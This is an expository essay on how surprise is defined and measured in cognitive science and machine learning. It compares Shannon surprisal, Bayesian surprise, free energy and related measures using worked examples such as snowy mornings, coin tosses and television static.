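# Surprise, subjective belief, and the gap between an agent's model and the world

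## Belief, probability and the two meanings of "what generates the data"

Surprise is an observer's reaction to something they did not expect. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it because it affects where people look, how quickly they learn and what they remember. Researchers often write an observer's expectations as probabilities, work out how those probabilities change when something happens, and use them to calculate how surprising the event was. The result depends on the observer's own account of how events come about, called the generative model. The generative process is what actually produces the events, and it may be nothing like the model.

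*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) begins with the example of a person who expects a warm, sunny morning because of the weather forecast, but opens the curtains to find the street covered in snow. The person feels surprised, and their pupils dilate. A neighbour who had seen a later forecast of snow would feel almost no surprise at the same sight. Surprise therefore cannot be a property of the snow itself.

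Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, turned this observation into two conditions that any definition of surprise has to meet. The first is uncertainty, which may come from real chance in the world, missing information or limited computing power. An observer who could predict the world completely, and in time, would never be surprised. The second is subjectivity. Surprise depends on the observer's expectations, so the same data can surprise one observer and not another, or surprise the same observer at one time and not at another. Itti and Baldi use "observer" broadly, and their examples range from a single synapse to a computer.

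*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a study from the self-driving car company Waymo, illustrates the point about time. It used a neural network that predicts where nearby vehicles will be a few moments later, and measured surprise as the difference between an earlier prediction and a current one. In both of the incidents analysed, a sudden cut-in and a sudden stop, the peak was lower when the earlier prediction was more recent. The drivers' manoeuvres were the same in every calculation, so only the age of the earlier prediction could account for the difference.

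### Degrees of belief as probabilities

In this field, a belief is a probability distribution over states of the world or over hypotheses. Beliefs come in degrees, so a person can believe to degree 0.1 that a cold front came through overnight, and they need not be conscious. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* describes probability in this sense as "the state of knowledge of an uncertain observer", rather than a frequency in the world.

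The classic argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability is a betting argument, made by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It treats a person's degree of belief in snow as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if it snows. Someone who believes to degree 0.6 that it will snow, and also to degree 0.6 that it won't, will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each outcome. They spend $1.20 and collect one dollar whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that a person's prices are safe from guaranteed loss if and only if they follow the probability rules. In 1954 Leonard Savage reached a similar result from preferences among actions, without fixed money bets. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

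People do not always meet the standard these arguments set. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices between urns in which many people violate Savage's axioms because they dislike unknown odds. A second limit, which matters more for the study of surprise, is that the arguments require beliefs to be consistent with each other but not to match the world. Someone who gives a blizzard in the Sahara tomorrow a probability of 0.9, and its absence 0.1, is coherent. So when Itti and Baldi call Bayesian probability the only consistent and optimal way to reason about uncertainty, "optimal" has to mean optimal given the observer's own beliefs.

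### From a model to a number

The notation below follows Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*. Write o for an observation and s for its hidden cause, something the agent cannot observe directly. The agent's generative model is a joint probability distribution over the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(o,s) = P(o|s) P(s)

The prior, P(s), is how probable the agent takes each cause to be before observing anything. The likelihood, P(o|s), is how probable the observation would be if that cause were at work. Together they are called "generative" because they can be used to produce imaginary data, by drawing a cause from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood given that cause.

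Adding up over all the causes gives the marginal probability of the observation, which is how strongly the agent expected it, all things considered:

P(o) = Σ P(o|s) P(s)

Bayes' theorem then turns the prior into a posterior, the belief about the cause once the observation is in:

P(s|o) = P(o|s) P(s) / P(o)

Causes that made the observation likely gain probability, and the others lose it. Surprisal, or Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the marginal probability:

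surprisal = −log P(o)

Surprise is zero for an event the agent was certain would happen, and it grows without limit as the probability the agent assigned to the event approaches zero. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

In an example with invented numbers, both neighbours give snow a probability of 0.7 if a cold front came through and 0.02 if none did. They differ only in their priors.

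| | Saw the early forecast | Saw the late bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a cold front | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Marginal probability of snow | 0.088 | 0.632 |
| Surprisal on seeing snow | 3.5 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Posterior probability of a cold front | 0.80 | 0.997 |

Experimenters do something similar with real people. *Tracking the Time Course of Bayesian Inference With Event-Related Potentials* measured brain responses to targets that followed more or less reliable cues, and fitted a learning model separately to each participant's response times. The same target could have different surprisals for two people, because each had their own model of the task and history of earlier trials. Surprisal is only one candidate for what "surprise" should mean. A competing family of measures is based on how far the belief moves.

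With two possible causes the sum for P(o) takes a few seconds. With all the arrangements of objects and lighting that could lie behind a single glance at a street, it is usually hopeless, and without P(o) the agent has neither its surprisal nor its exact posterior. The standard way round this is to work with an approximate posterior, Q(s), also known as the recognition density: the agent's current best guess about the causes. To say how good the guess is one needs a distance of sorts between distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

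KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(s) log [Q(s) / P(s)]

This is the log-ratio of the two distributions, averaged under Q. It is never negative and is zero only when Q and P are identical. Swapping Q and P generally changes the result, so it is not a true distance.

Variational free energy puts the two pieces together:

F = −log P(o) + KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s|o))

Free energy, F, is surprisal plus a penalty for a poor guess, Q. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. The agent cannot compute either term separately, but it can compute their total, because F also equals the average, under Q, of log Q(s) − log P(o,s). That expression involves only the guess and the generative model, both of which the agent has. The agent can therefore reduce F without computing the intractable sum over s.

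Suppose the first neighbour sees the snow and lazily settles on a probability of 0.50 for the cold front, when Bayes' theorem would have given 0.80. The KL divergence from the exact posterior is 0.31 bits (0.27 in the other direction), so free energy is 3.82 bits against a surprisal of 3.51. Thinking harder can remove only the 0.31 bits, because the model and the observation have already fixed the surprisal. To lower the surprisal, the agent must change the model, or act so that its next observations are ones the model makes probable. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a robotics tutorial, separates changing the model from improving the inference by giving the generative model and the recognition model separate parameters. Minimising free energy adjusts both.

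These formulas do not refer to the true causes of the snow. The observation o is the only term that comes from the world, and everything else belongs to the agent.

### Three theories that use these quantities

When applying this mathematics to minds, writers often conflate predictive processing, active inference and the free-energy principle. Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain perceives and learns by predicting its sensory signals and reducing the prediction error, the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one. The brain weights each error by its precision, the inverse of variance, so errors from signals it takes to be unreliable count for less. Active inference also covers action. An agent revises its beliefs to lower the free energy of what it has already observed, and chooses among courses of action by their expected free energy, a score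 that *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* divides into the pursuit of preferred outcomes and the reduction of uncertainty. The free-energy principle, from which active inference derives, is more abstract. It holds that anything that persists and interacts with its surroundings only through a boundary can be described as if it were minimising free energy, whether or not it is a brain, or even alive.

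The differences affect what could count as evidence. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) distinguish active inference as a principle, which follows from assumptions about living systems, from active inference as a process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations and neurons that might carry it out. Brain recordings can count against a process theory, but it is much less clear what recording could count against the principle. Da Costa and colleagues also explain that the agent's model may assign higher probability to outcomes the agent prefers. Surprisal under such a model measures departure from what the agent wants as well as from what it would neutrally forecast, so a low value does not by itself show that the agent predicts well.

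### The other thing that generates the data

The generative process is the causal structure of the world that actually produces an agent's observations. In the snow example, it is the atmosphere. Friston, Parr and de Vries (2017), in *The graphical brain*, stress that process and model form a loop in which the process produces observations, the agent uses them to update its beliefs, the beliefs guide action, and action changes what the process produces next. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) treats the process as the ground truth, which the model is meant to approximate or, ideally, match. Researchers disagree about whether an agent's model should aim for this.

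Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, formally define both the generative process and the generative model. Their process consists of a set of states, a set of observations, a set of actions and two maps. A transition map gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action, and an emission map gives the probabilities of observations in each state. Their model is a probability distribution over sequences of states and observations, the agent's policy (its plan of action), and two arrays of numbers, A and B. The agent learns these arrays as approximations of the emission map and the transition map, and updates them at intervals from experience. So the process is a mechanism with one actual state at any moment, while the model also contains the agent's uncertainty about that mechanism. The policy appears only in the model,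 as an unknown that the agent has to infer; the process receives actions one at a time.

The term "generative process" is used in two ways. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024) point out in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* that, in practice, the distinction between generative model and generative process comes up when somebody writes a simulation. The programmer has to specify the agent's surroundings as well as its model, and calls the code for the surroundings the generative process. That code is also a scientific model. It defines what is true for the simulated agent, but it is still the scientist's hypothesis about the real world. Outside a simulation, nobody has the equations, so the generative process can only mean the world itself.

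An agent's model can differ from the process that generates its data in its variables, structure or parameters. Suppose a resident checks every morning whether the pavement is wet. Rain falls on three nights in ten, and a street-cleaning truck sprays the road on Mondays and Thursdays regardless of the weather. The resident could have the wrong variables, either because they don't know about the truck and attribute every wet morning to rain, or because they believe in a leaking water main that does not exist. They could know about both rain and the truck but have the wrong structure, thinking that the council cancels the truck after a rainy night when its schedule does not depend on rain. Or they could have the right variables and structure but a wrong parameter, believing that it rains on one night in ten.

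The research includes examples of each kind of difference. On variables, Da Costa and colleagues note that the hidden states in an agent's model "may or may not exist in the external world". *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze task for simulated agents that shows how structure can matter. The agent collects rewards at goals in the repeating order A, B, C, B. At B, it has to remember whether it came from A or C to know where to go next. A model in which the next goal depends only on the present location leaves out the dependence on the previous goal. The version of the agent that learned the correct cycle could represent B with two separate states.

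People also seem to make the opposite structural error, assuming dependence where there is none. Modirshanechi and colleagues, who do not assume that the world behaves as the agent supposes, cite work by Florent Meyniel and others on sequences of two stimuli. Meyniel's group could explain many experimental findings by assuming that participants track how often one stimulus follows another, even when the experimenters had made the stimuli independent. Participants may also expect sudden changes in the odds when the odds are constant. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from how well a model fits behaviour, but it suggests that structural mismatch is common.

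The mildest kind of error is a wrong parameter value. The resident who thinks rain is rare can keep the same model and correct one number over many mornings. Torresan and colleagues' agent also has only parameters to learn, the entries of A and B, because its model has the same form as the process. The resident who has never heard of the truck would need a different model, because no parameter values would make the current one match the process. Statisticians call this misspecification.

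The plainest case of misspecification is small enough to work through by hand. A lamp flashes once a second and strictly alternates: red, blue, red, blue, with no exceptions. Anyone who knew the rule and had seen the last flash could name the next. The agent watching the lamp has a different model. It assumes that every flash is an independent draw, as if from a very large urn of red and blue balls, with a fixed but unknown frequency of red, θ. Its belief is a distribution over θ, and at the start it favours no value between 0 and 1 over any other. If r of the first n flashes are red, the probability of that exact sequence for a given θ is

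θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r)

and the order of the colours does not appear in the expression at all. The agent sees every flash correctly and applies Bayes' theorem exactly, so its recognition density equals the true posterior under its model and its free energy equals its surprisal. It has made no mistake in observation or in calculation. But the lamp follows a rule about order, for which the model has no place, and no value of θ can turn independent draws into strict alternation.

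## Surprise as improbability and surprise as change of belief

Before the lamp's first flash, the agent watching it considers red and blue equally likely, so a red flash has a surprisal of 1 bit. After a hundred flashes, fifty of each colour, the agent still considers the colours equally likely, and the surprisal of a red flash is still 1 bit. But by then another flash barely changes the agent's belief about θ, the frequency of red. On one common measure, the first flash changes that belief by 0.44 bits and the hundred-and-first changes it by 0.007 bits.

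Researchers have two views of surprise. On one view, an event is surprising to the extent that the agent's model made it improbable, and the natural measure is surprisal. On the other, an event is surprising to the extent that it changes the agent's beliefs, and the measure is Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence between the agent's prior and posterior.

### The case for improbability

Surprisal is closer than change of belief to the ordinary meaning of "surprise". Modirshanechi and colleagues quote the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines surprise as "the feeling or emotion excited by something unexpected". If the feeling is left out and "unexpected" is read as "unlikely under the current belief", this definition is close to surprisal. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, likewise report wide agreement that surprise comes from a mismatch between an expectation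 and what happens. For such a mismatch, the agent needs only a prediction and an outcome, not rival theories about why the outcome occurred.

A further argument is that surprise comes before learning and triggers it, as psychologists who study conditioning have long held. In an effect known as blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye. It then meets the tone and a light together, followed by the same puff, and fails to learn that the light predicts anything. Leon Kamin suggested that the puff no longer surprised the animal because the tone already predicted it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in which the change in a cue's predictive strength is proportional to λ − V, the mismatch between the level of prediction that the outcome can support (λ) and the combined prediction from all the cues present (V).

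Bayesian surprise measures a change in belief, so it arises only after the agent has updated its belief. Barto and colleagues point out that this makes it a result of learning and not its direct cause. This is a reason to doubt that Bayesian surprise triggers learning, but it can still measure how much the agent learned from an event. The contrast between error correction and Bayesian learning is also not sharp, since error correction can approximate Bayesian learning and sometimes reproduces it exactly.

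Surprisal has also done well in experiments, especially on language. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which a word's surprisal correlates with its reading time and with the size of the N400, a brain response that grows as words become less predictable. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, an approximation to surprisal predicted listeners' ratings of unpredictability well, and Bayesian surprise did much worse.

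Several other measures belong to the same family. One is state prediction error, 1 − P(o), which Jan Gläscher and colleagues introduced in 2010. An event with a probability of one in a hundred has a state prediction error of 0.99 and a surprisal of 6.6 bits. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the values are 0.999999 and 19.9 bits. The two measures space events differently but always rank them in the same order. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, because an experimenter can predict a response equally well from either.

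Absolute error and squared error compare the outcome with a single predicted value, usually the mean of the agent's forecast. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, squared error ranks outcomes just as surprisal does. With other forecasts, the two rankings can differ. Suppose a passenger thinks the bus is equally likely to come at 8.00 or 8.20 and very unlikely to come in between. The mean of this forecast is 8.10, so a bus that arrives at 8.10 produces no error, although the passenger thought that time nearly impossible.

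### Television static

The best-known argument against surprisal concerns static, the random black-and-white "snow" on an old television with no signal. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) proposed Bayesian surprise partly to explain how the most boring of all programmes can carry the most Shannon information. If a screen has 300,000 pixels, each black or white with equal probability, every frame has a surprisal of 300,000 bits. The viewer is still bored, because they recognised the picture as static some time ago and learn nothing more from each new arrangement of dots.

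Baldi resolves the paradox by separating the onset of the static from what follows. When static first replaces a programme, surprisal and Bayesian surprise are both high. The viewer's beliefs change a lot because the static could be due to a storm, a toddler at the controls or a military coup. A few seconds later, the viewer expects random dots, so each new frame barely changes their beliefs. Bayesian surprise falls to almost nothing, while surprisal stays enormous. Baldi adds that a more sophisticated model of television pictures would not solve the problem, since it would still make static highly improbable.

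Itti and Baldi make the same point about outliers, observations that fit the agent's best model badly. An observation with a probability of one in a million under each of two hypotheses is a strong outlier, but it favours neither hypothesis, and an agent would waste its attention by studying it. In their 2009 paper, Itti and Baldi state that only data which substantially affect an observer's beliefs are surprising, however rare the data are.

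Barto and colleagues describe a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber's group to reward machines for changes in their beliefs. Such a machine seeks out places where it is still learning and leaves those it has already mastered or that have no regularities to learn. A machine rewarded for surprisal would keep watching the static.

Baldi's deeper objection is that Shannon devised his theory for transmitting messages, regardless of what they mean to the receiver. The genome of the AIDS virus, about 10,000 letters long, matters greatly to a medical researcher but hardly at all to a layperson. Baldi argues that data could inform two observers differently even if both gave it the same probability. In *Of bits and wows*, Baldi and Itti (2010) therefore measure the information in data by its effect on the observer.

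### Two agents and a coin

Two observers can agree on the probability of an outcome and still learn different amounts from seeing it. Suppose a coin is tossed once and lands heads. Before the toss, agent A is certain that the coin is fair. Agent B is sure that it is heavily biased but does not know which way, so it splits its belief evenly between a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of heads. Both agents therefore give heads a probability of 0.5.

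| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the toss | Certain the coin is fair | 0.5 on "biased to heads", 0.5 on "biased to tails" |
| Surprisal of heads | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Belief after the toss | Certain the coin is fair | 0.9 on "biased to heads", 0.1 on "biased to tails" |
| KL(posterior ‖ prior) | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| KL(prior ‖ posterior) | 0 | 0.74 bits |

State prediction error is also the same for both agents, at 0.5. No measure in that family can show that B has just learned a good deal about the coin while A has learned nothing.

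B has two values for Bayesian surprise because KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and researchers have not settled on an order. Baldi's 2002 paper puts the prior first, as do Modirshanechi and colleagues and *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016). Itti and Baldi put the posterior first and call the unit a "wow" when the logarithm is to base 2. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* also put the posterior first.

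The asymmetry matters a great deal when an observation rules something out, although Baldi thought it seldom matters. Suppose an agent gives a 0.01 probability to a coin having two heads, otherwise takes it to be fair, and then sees tails. With the posterior first, Bayesian surprise is about 0.015 bits, which seems right for ruling out an unlikely possibility. With the prior first, it is infinite, because the posterior gives zero probability to something the prior allowed.

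Bayesian surprise also depends on how observations are grouped. If B's second toss lands tails, B returns to an even split. B's surprisals for the two tosses are 1 bit and 2.47 bits, which add up to 3.47 bits, the surprisal of "heads, then tails" treated as one event. The Bayesian surprises, computed with the posterior first, are 0.53 and 0.74 bits. But if B had learned both results at once, its beliefs would not have changed and its Bayesian surprise would have been zero. This is a reason to prefer surprisal for keeping a running total of surprise.

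### How the two quantities are related

Write h for a hypothesis about how the observations arise, such as "biased to heads". Bayes' theorem can be rearranged to give

P(h) / P(h|o) = P(o) / P(o|h)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the prior turns the left-hand side into Bayesian surprise with the prior first:

KL(prior ‖ posterior) = Σ P(h) [−log P(o|h)] − [−log P(o)]

The sum is the expected surprisal, which is the observation's surprisal under each hypothesis, averaged using the agent's prior. Subtracting the actual surprisal leaves Bayesian surprise. For agent B, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits under "biased to heads" and 3.32 bits under "biased to tails". The average is 1.74 bits and the actual surprisal is 1 bit, so Bayesian surprise is 0.74 bits. Agent A has only one hypothesis, so its average is also 1 bit and its Bayesian surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise in this form measures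 how much the agent's hypotheses differ in the probability they assign to the observation.

Baldi derived this identity in 2002, and Modirshanechi and colleagues show that it holds in a stable environment, where whatever h describes doesn't change between observations. If the coin might be swapped between tosses, the equation has extra terms, and "the prior" could mean either B's belief after the last toss or that belief adjusted for a possible swap.

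With the posterior first, the same algebra gives a different result:

KL(posterior ‖ prior) = [−log P(o)] − Σ P(h|o) [−log P(o|h)]

This splits surprisal into a change of belief and a remainder. Of agent B's 1 bit, 0.53 is change of belief and 0.47 is the surprisal that heads would still have, averaged over B's updated beliefs about the coin. For agent A, the whole bit is remainder. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* calls the remainder "perceived uncertainty" and treats total surprisal as a measure of how arousing an event is. When the possible observations are discrete, the remainder cannot be negative, so the change of belief, measured in this direction, cannot exceed the event's surprisal.

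The two measures of surprise are sometimes equal. Zarcone and colleagues cite Roger Levy's result that a word's surprisal equals the KL divergence between the listener's beliefs about the whole utterance before and after the word. This holds because each possible utterance either has that word in that place or does not. Once the listener discards the utterances that don't fit, the word has probability 1 under each one that remains.

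Levy's result also applies to television static. If the viewer's hypotheses are about which exact pattern of dots is on the screen, each frame rules out all but one of them, and Bayesian surprise is 300,000 bits per frame, the same as surprisal. It falls to zero only if the hypotheses are about something coarser, such as whether the set is receiving a signal. Surprisal is also close to zero if the event is described as "more static" rather than as a particular frame. Zarcone and colleagues illustrate this dependence on description with a viewer who neither understands English nor knows the English-speaking channels. To this viewer, CNN and the BBC are both "channels I don't understand", so which one is on hardly affects their beliefs.

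Surprisal therefore fails to explain the viewer's boredom with static only when it is calculated pixel by pixel. The coin example is a better argument for Bayesian surprise, because both agents describe the observation in the same way and expect it equally.

### Events that startle without teaching

Defenders of surprisal can offer counterexamples to Bayesian surprise. Suppose agent A is certain that its coin is fair and sees twenty heads in a row. The run has a surprisal of 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because A's belief cannot change. It would be odd to conclude that A has nothing to be surprised about. Similarly, someone whose toaster pops up with a bang at a moment they can never quite predict may be startled every morning without learning anything new about toasters.

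The run of heads is an awkward example for surprisal too, since any other exact sequence of twenty tosses also has a surprisal of 20 bits, yet an ordinary mix of heads and tails surprises nobody. *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) gives a similar case from simplicity theory, a proposed account of what people find unexpected. In a fair lottery, people find the draw 11111 more unexpected than 64178, although the two are equally probable. According to the theory, an event is unexpected when it is much easier to describe than to produce. All five-digit draws are equally hard to produce, but 11111 can be described very briefly as "five ones".

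A Bayesian can explain the lottery differently, by doubting that anyone is quite certain it is fair. Suppose a player thinks there is a one in a million chance that someone rigged the lottery to produce five identical digits, with each digit equally likely. After 11111, that probability rises to about one in a hundred. After 64178, it falls to zero, which is a negligible change. Zarcone and colleagues report a similar account by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, in which a coincidence is an event that an alternative explanation would have made more likely, but that explanation does not yet have enough support for the observer to adopt it.

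This explanation works for the lottery and the twenty heads, where a small doubt about fairness is reasonable, but not for the toaster, because the owner has no suppressed theory that the bang supports. To count the jump as Bayesian surprise, a theorist would have to include passing beliefs such as "the toast will stay down for the next second" among the hypotheses, which would make Bayesian surprise more like surprisal.

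A large change of belief does not make an event important. Zarcone and colleagues describe Bayesian surprise as weighting a stimulus by its usefulness or relevance, but Baldi kept relevance separate. In his example, someone looking for a car on the web comes across a picture of Marilyn Monroe, which is very surprising but has little to do with cars.

### Eighteen definitions

By 2022, Modirshanechi and colleagues had collected and sorted ten measures of surprise, with 18 definitions in total because most of the measures come in two versions. There are two versions mainly because an agent that believes its environment can change abruptly may or may not allow for a change when it predicts the next observation. In experiments by Matthew Nassar and colleagues, people predicted as though no change was coming and considered the possibility only after seeing the outcome.

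To compare the measures, Modirshanechi and colleagues placed them in one general model. The agent sees a cue and then an observation. It assumes that the observation comes from a distribution with a hidden parameter, which has a fixed probability of being redrawn at each step. The model is the agent's own and need not match the real environment, so all 18 definitions depend only on the observation, the cue and the agent's belief. For the agent watching the alternating lamp, the surprise values would be the same if the lamp were random and happened to produce the same flashes.

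Their technical classification sorts measures into three classes by how much of the agent's belief they use. Probabilistic mismatch measures use only the probability the agent gave to what happened. Observation mismatch measures use only one predicted value, like the passenger's 8.10. Belief mismatch measures need the agent's whole distribution over the hidden parameter.

A second classification sorts the measures by what they quantify. Earlier writers had distinguished "puzzlement", when the agent cannot make sense of an observation, from "enlightenment", when an observation changes the agent's belief. Modirshanechi and colleagues renamed enlightenment "information gain" and divided puzzlement into prediction, change-point detection and confidence correction.

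| Measure | What it compares | Technical class | Conceptual category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | The observation with its predicted probability | Probabilistic mismatch | Prediction |
| State prediction error | The observation with its predicted probability | Probabilistic mismatch | Prediction |
| Bayes factor surprise | The observation's probability under the original prior and under the current belief | Probabilistic mismatch | Change-point detection |
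| Absolute error | Predicted and actual values | Observation mismatch | Prediction |
| Squared error | Predicted and actual values | Observation mismatch | Prediction |
| Unsigned reward prediction error | Predicted and actual rewards | Observation mismatch | Prediction |
| Bayesian surprise | Beliefs before and after | Belief mismatch | Information gain |
| Postdictive surprise | Predictions before and after | Belief mismatch | Information gain |
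| Confidence-corrected surprise | The current belief and what a newcomer would conclude from the observation | Belief mismatch | Confidence correction |
| Minimised free energy | The observation with its predicted probability, plus any error left in the approximate posterior | Belief mismatch | Prediction |

Free energy shows why both classifications are needed. Calculating it requires a full distribution over the hidden parameter, so technically it belongs with Bayesian surprise, but it approximates surprisal, which concerns prediction. Postdictive surprise, which Antonio Kolossa and colleagues introduced in 2015, measures the change in what the agent expects to see next. After agent B's first toss, B's probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.82. With the earlier prediction as the first argument of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this change is 0.38 bits, about half the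 change in B's belief about the coin.

Surprisal and state prediction error are always indistinguishable in the technical sense. Surprisal and Bayes factor surprise become indistinguishable when the agent's original prior makes every observation equally likely. This is the case in many standard tasks, so researchers cannot use those tasks to tell which of the two a person is responding to. Bayesian surprise is not a function of surprisal alone, as the example of the two coin-tossers shows, and a well-designed experiment can separate them. Modirshanechi and colleagues speculate that the brain computes at least one measure from each of the four conceptual categories and uses them for different purposes, which would mean that it uses both improbability and change of belief.

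### Newer proposals

Researchers have continued to propose measures, usually to fix a particular fault in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate the fault in surprisal with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each throw lands somewhere very improbable, yet nobody is surprised or learns anything. An earlier remedy, residual information surprise, subtracts the surprisal of the most probable outcome from the surprisal of the actual one. The result is always zero for the dartboard, and would also be zero for television static and for both coin-tossers. The measure therefore avoids labelling every dart throw as surprising, but it doesn't reflect what B has learned. Wang and colleagues object that only an all-knowing observer could find the most probable outcome. That is true of the real probabilities, but an agent can search its own model for the outcome it considers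 most likely.

*Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) separates Shannon's notion of surprise from the Bayesian one and adds another sense used in statistical practice, in which a hypothesis is surprising if the data count strongly against it. Statisticians commonly calculate the information against the hypothesis, in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme if the hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.05 gives 4.3 bits, slightly more than the evidence that four heads in a row provide against a fair coin. This kind of surprise comes from comparing a hypothesis with data, and the statistician needs no prior probability for the hypothesis.

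Wang and colleagues' own measure, mutual information surprise, is a larger departure. They have in mind autonomous systems, such as robotic laboratories, that choose inputs x and observe outputs y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. If Î(n) is the estimate of it from the first n observations, then the surprise of the next m observations is

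MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

A large positive value means that the system's grasp of the relationship between inputs and outputs has improved. A negative value suggests that learning has stalled or gone backwards. Some change is to be expected, because in a large space of possible outcomes the estimate creeps upwards as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues therefore count a change as surprising only if it falls outside the band

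log(n + m) − log n ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) · log(n + m) / (n + m)

where ρ is the tolerated rate of false alarms. The measure is meant to overcome two limitations that they find in both older families. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise each score one observation at a time, and each gives an alarm only when it is high. Mutual information surprise scores a run of observations and can give an alarm in either direction.

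The experimenters tested the measure on a simple rule, in which the output is the remainder after dividing the input by ten. The measure stayed inside its band while the system explored new inputs at random. It fell below the band when the system sampled the same point a hundred times, and again when the experimenters replaced the outputs with random digits. It rose above the band when noise disappeared and when a new region produced new outputs. Surprisal and a form of Bayesian surprise fluctuated with no clear pattern. In a simulated pollution-mapping task, a policy based on the new measure cut the average error of four sampling methods by 24% to 76%.

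These results support using the measure to monitor learning, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The older measures relied on a predictor suited to smooth functions, and the remainder rule jumps from 9 back to 0, so the predictor may have caused some of their erratic behaviour. The band also assumes far more possible outputs than observations, whereas most of the tests had ten outputs and began with a hundred observations, so the authors had to adjust for this. More fundamentally, mutual information surprise needs at least two new observations and does not use the agent's prior belief. It has no value for a single snowy morning, so it is not an alternative to surprisal or Bayesian surprise for explaining what surprises someone who opens the curtains.

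Wang and colleagues also object that Bayesian surprise makes agents "stubborn". As data accumulate, each new observation moves the posterior less, so an agent may overlook an important rare event. Their example is Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. They argue that one such observation would barely have shifted a belief built on all the earlier ones. Baldi had already derived in 2002 that, in simple cases, Bayesian surprise shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. He took this as a sign that the agent was learning, but warned that low surprise does not show that the agent has a good model, since the whole class of models may be unsatisfactory. At its hundred-and-first flash, the lamp agent has low surprise even though its whole class of models is unsatisfactory.

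The decline is not inevitable, however. If an agent with the lamp watcher's starting belief sees a thousand heads in a row and then one tails, the tails has a surprisal of 10 bits. Bayesian surprise with the prior first is 0.83 bits, nearly twice its value for the first toss, because the agent had come to think that tails was extremely rare and a single example roughly doubles its estimate of how often tails occurs. Whether long experience makes an agent stubborn depends on what its hypotheses are about. One exception would hardly change a belief about the average lifetime of particles, but it could considerably change a belief about how often exceptions occur. For agents that do become stubborn, Wang and colleagues mention an existing remedy, confidence-corrected surprise, which replaces the agent's posterior with the one that an agent with no earlier experience would reach from the latest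 observation alone.

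## Surprise as conflict with a belief the agent is committed to

*Balancing New Against Old Information* argues that "unlikely" and "unexpected" mean different things. On this view, an event is surprising only if it contradicts an expectation the agent actually holds, so high surprisal is not enough. In the paper's example, a driver parks at a shopping centre next to a green BMW X3 with a 5 in its number plate. The chance of parking next to that exact car was tiny, but the driver isn't surprised because they expected no car in particular. At an office car park where the same small red car stands in the next space every morning, the BMW might well be a surprise, whatever its number plate.

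### Schemas and mismatches

The psychological version of this view grew out of work by Wulf-Uwe Meyer's group at Bielefeld. In *Surprise*, Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel describe it in terms of schemas, organised sets of beliefs about a kind of object, event or situation. They propose that people have an innate mechanism that constantly compares their active schemas with new information, without their noticing. While the two match, perception and action run more or less automatically. If the discrepancy passes a threshold, the mechanism interrupts what the person is doing, their attention shifts to the event, and they feel surprised. They then typically check that the event really happened, look for its cause, and work out whether it is good or bad and whether they need to act. Finally, they revise the schema if necessary.

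In this theory, any belief is an expectation, including beliefs about the past and timeless facts. Someone can be surprised that a train has already left, or that a theorem follows from certain axioms.

The beliefs also need not be in the person's mind at the time. Suppose Mary is waiting in her office for Bob. She hears a knock, and Bill comes in. Reisenzein and colleagues call Bill's arrival "misexpected" because it conflicts with a specific belief that Mary had in mind. On another day, Mary expects nobody but believes Bill is at a conference abroad. If he walks in, she is surprised again because his arrival conflicts with this background belief. Background beliefs explain how people can be surprised by things they had not been thinking about. They also make the theory harder to test, since almost any event contradicts some background belief if the theorist can choose the belief afterwards.

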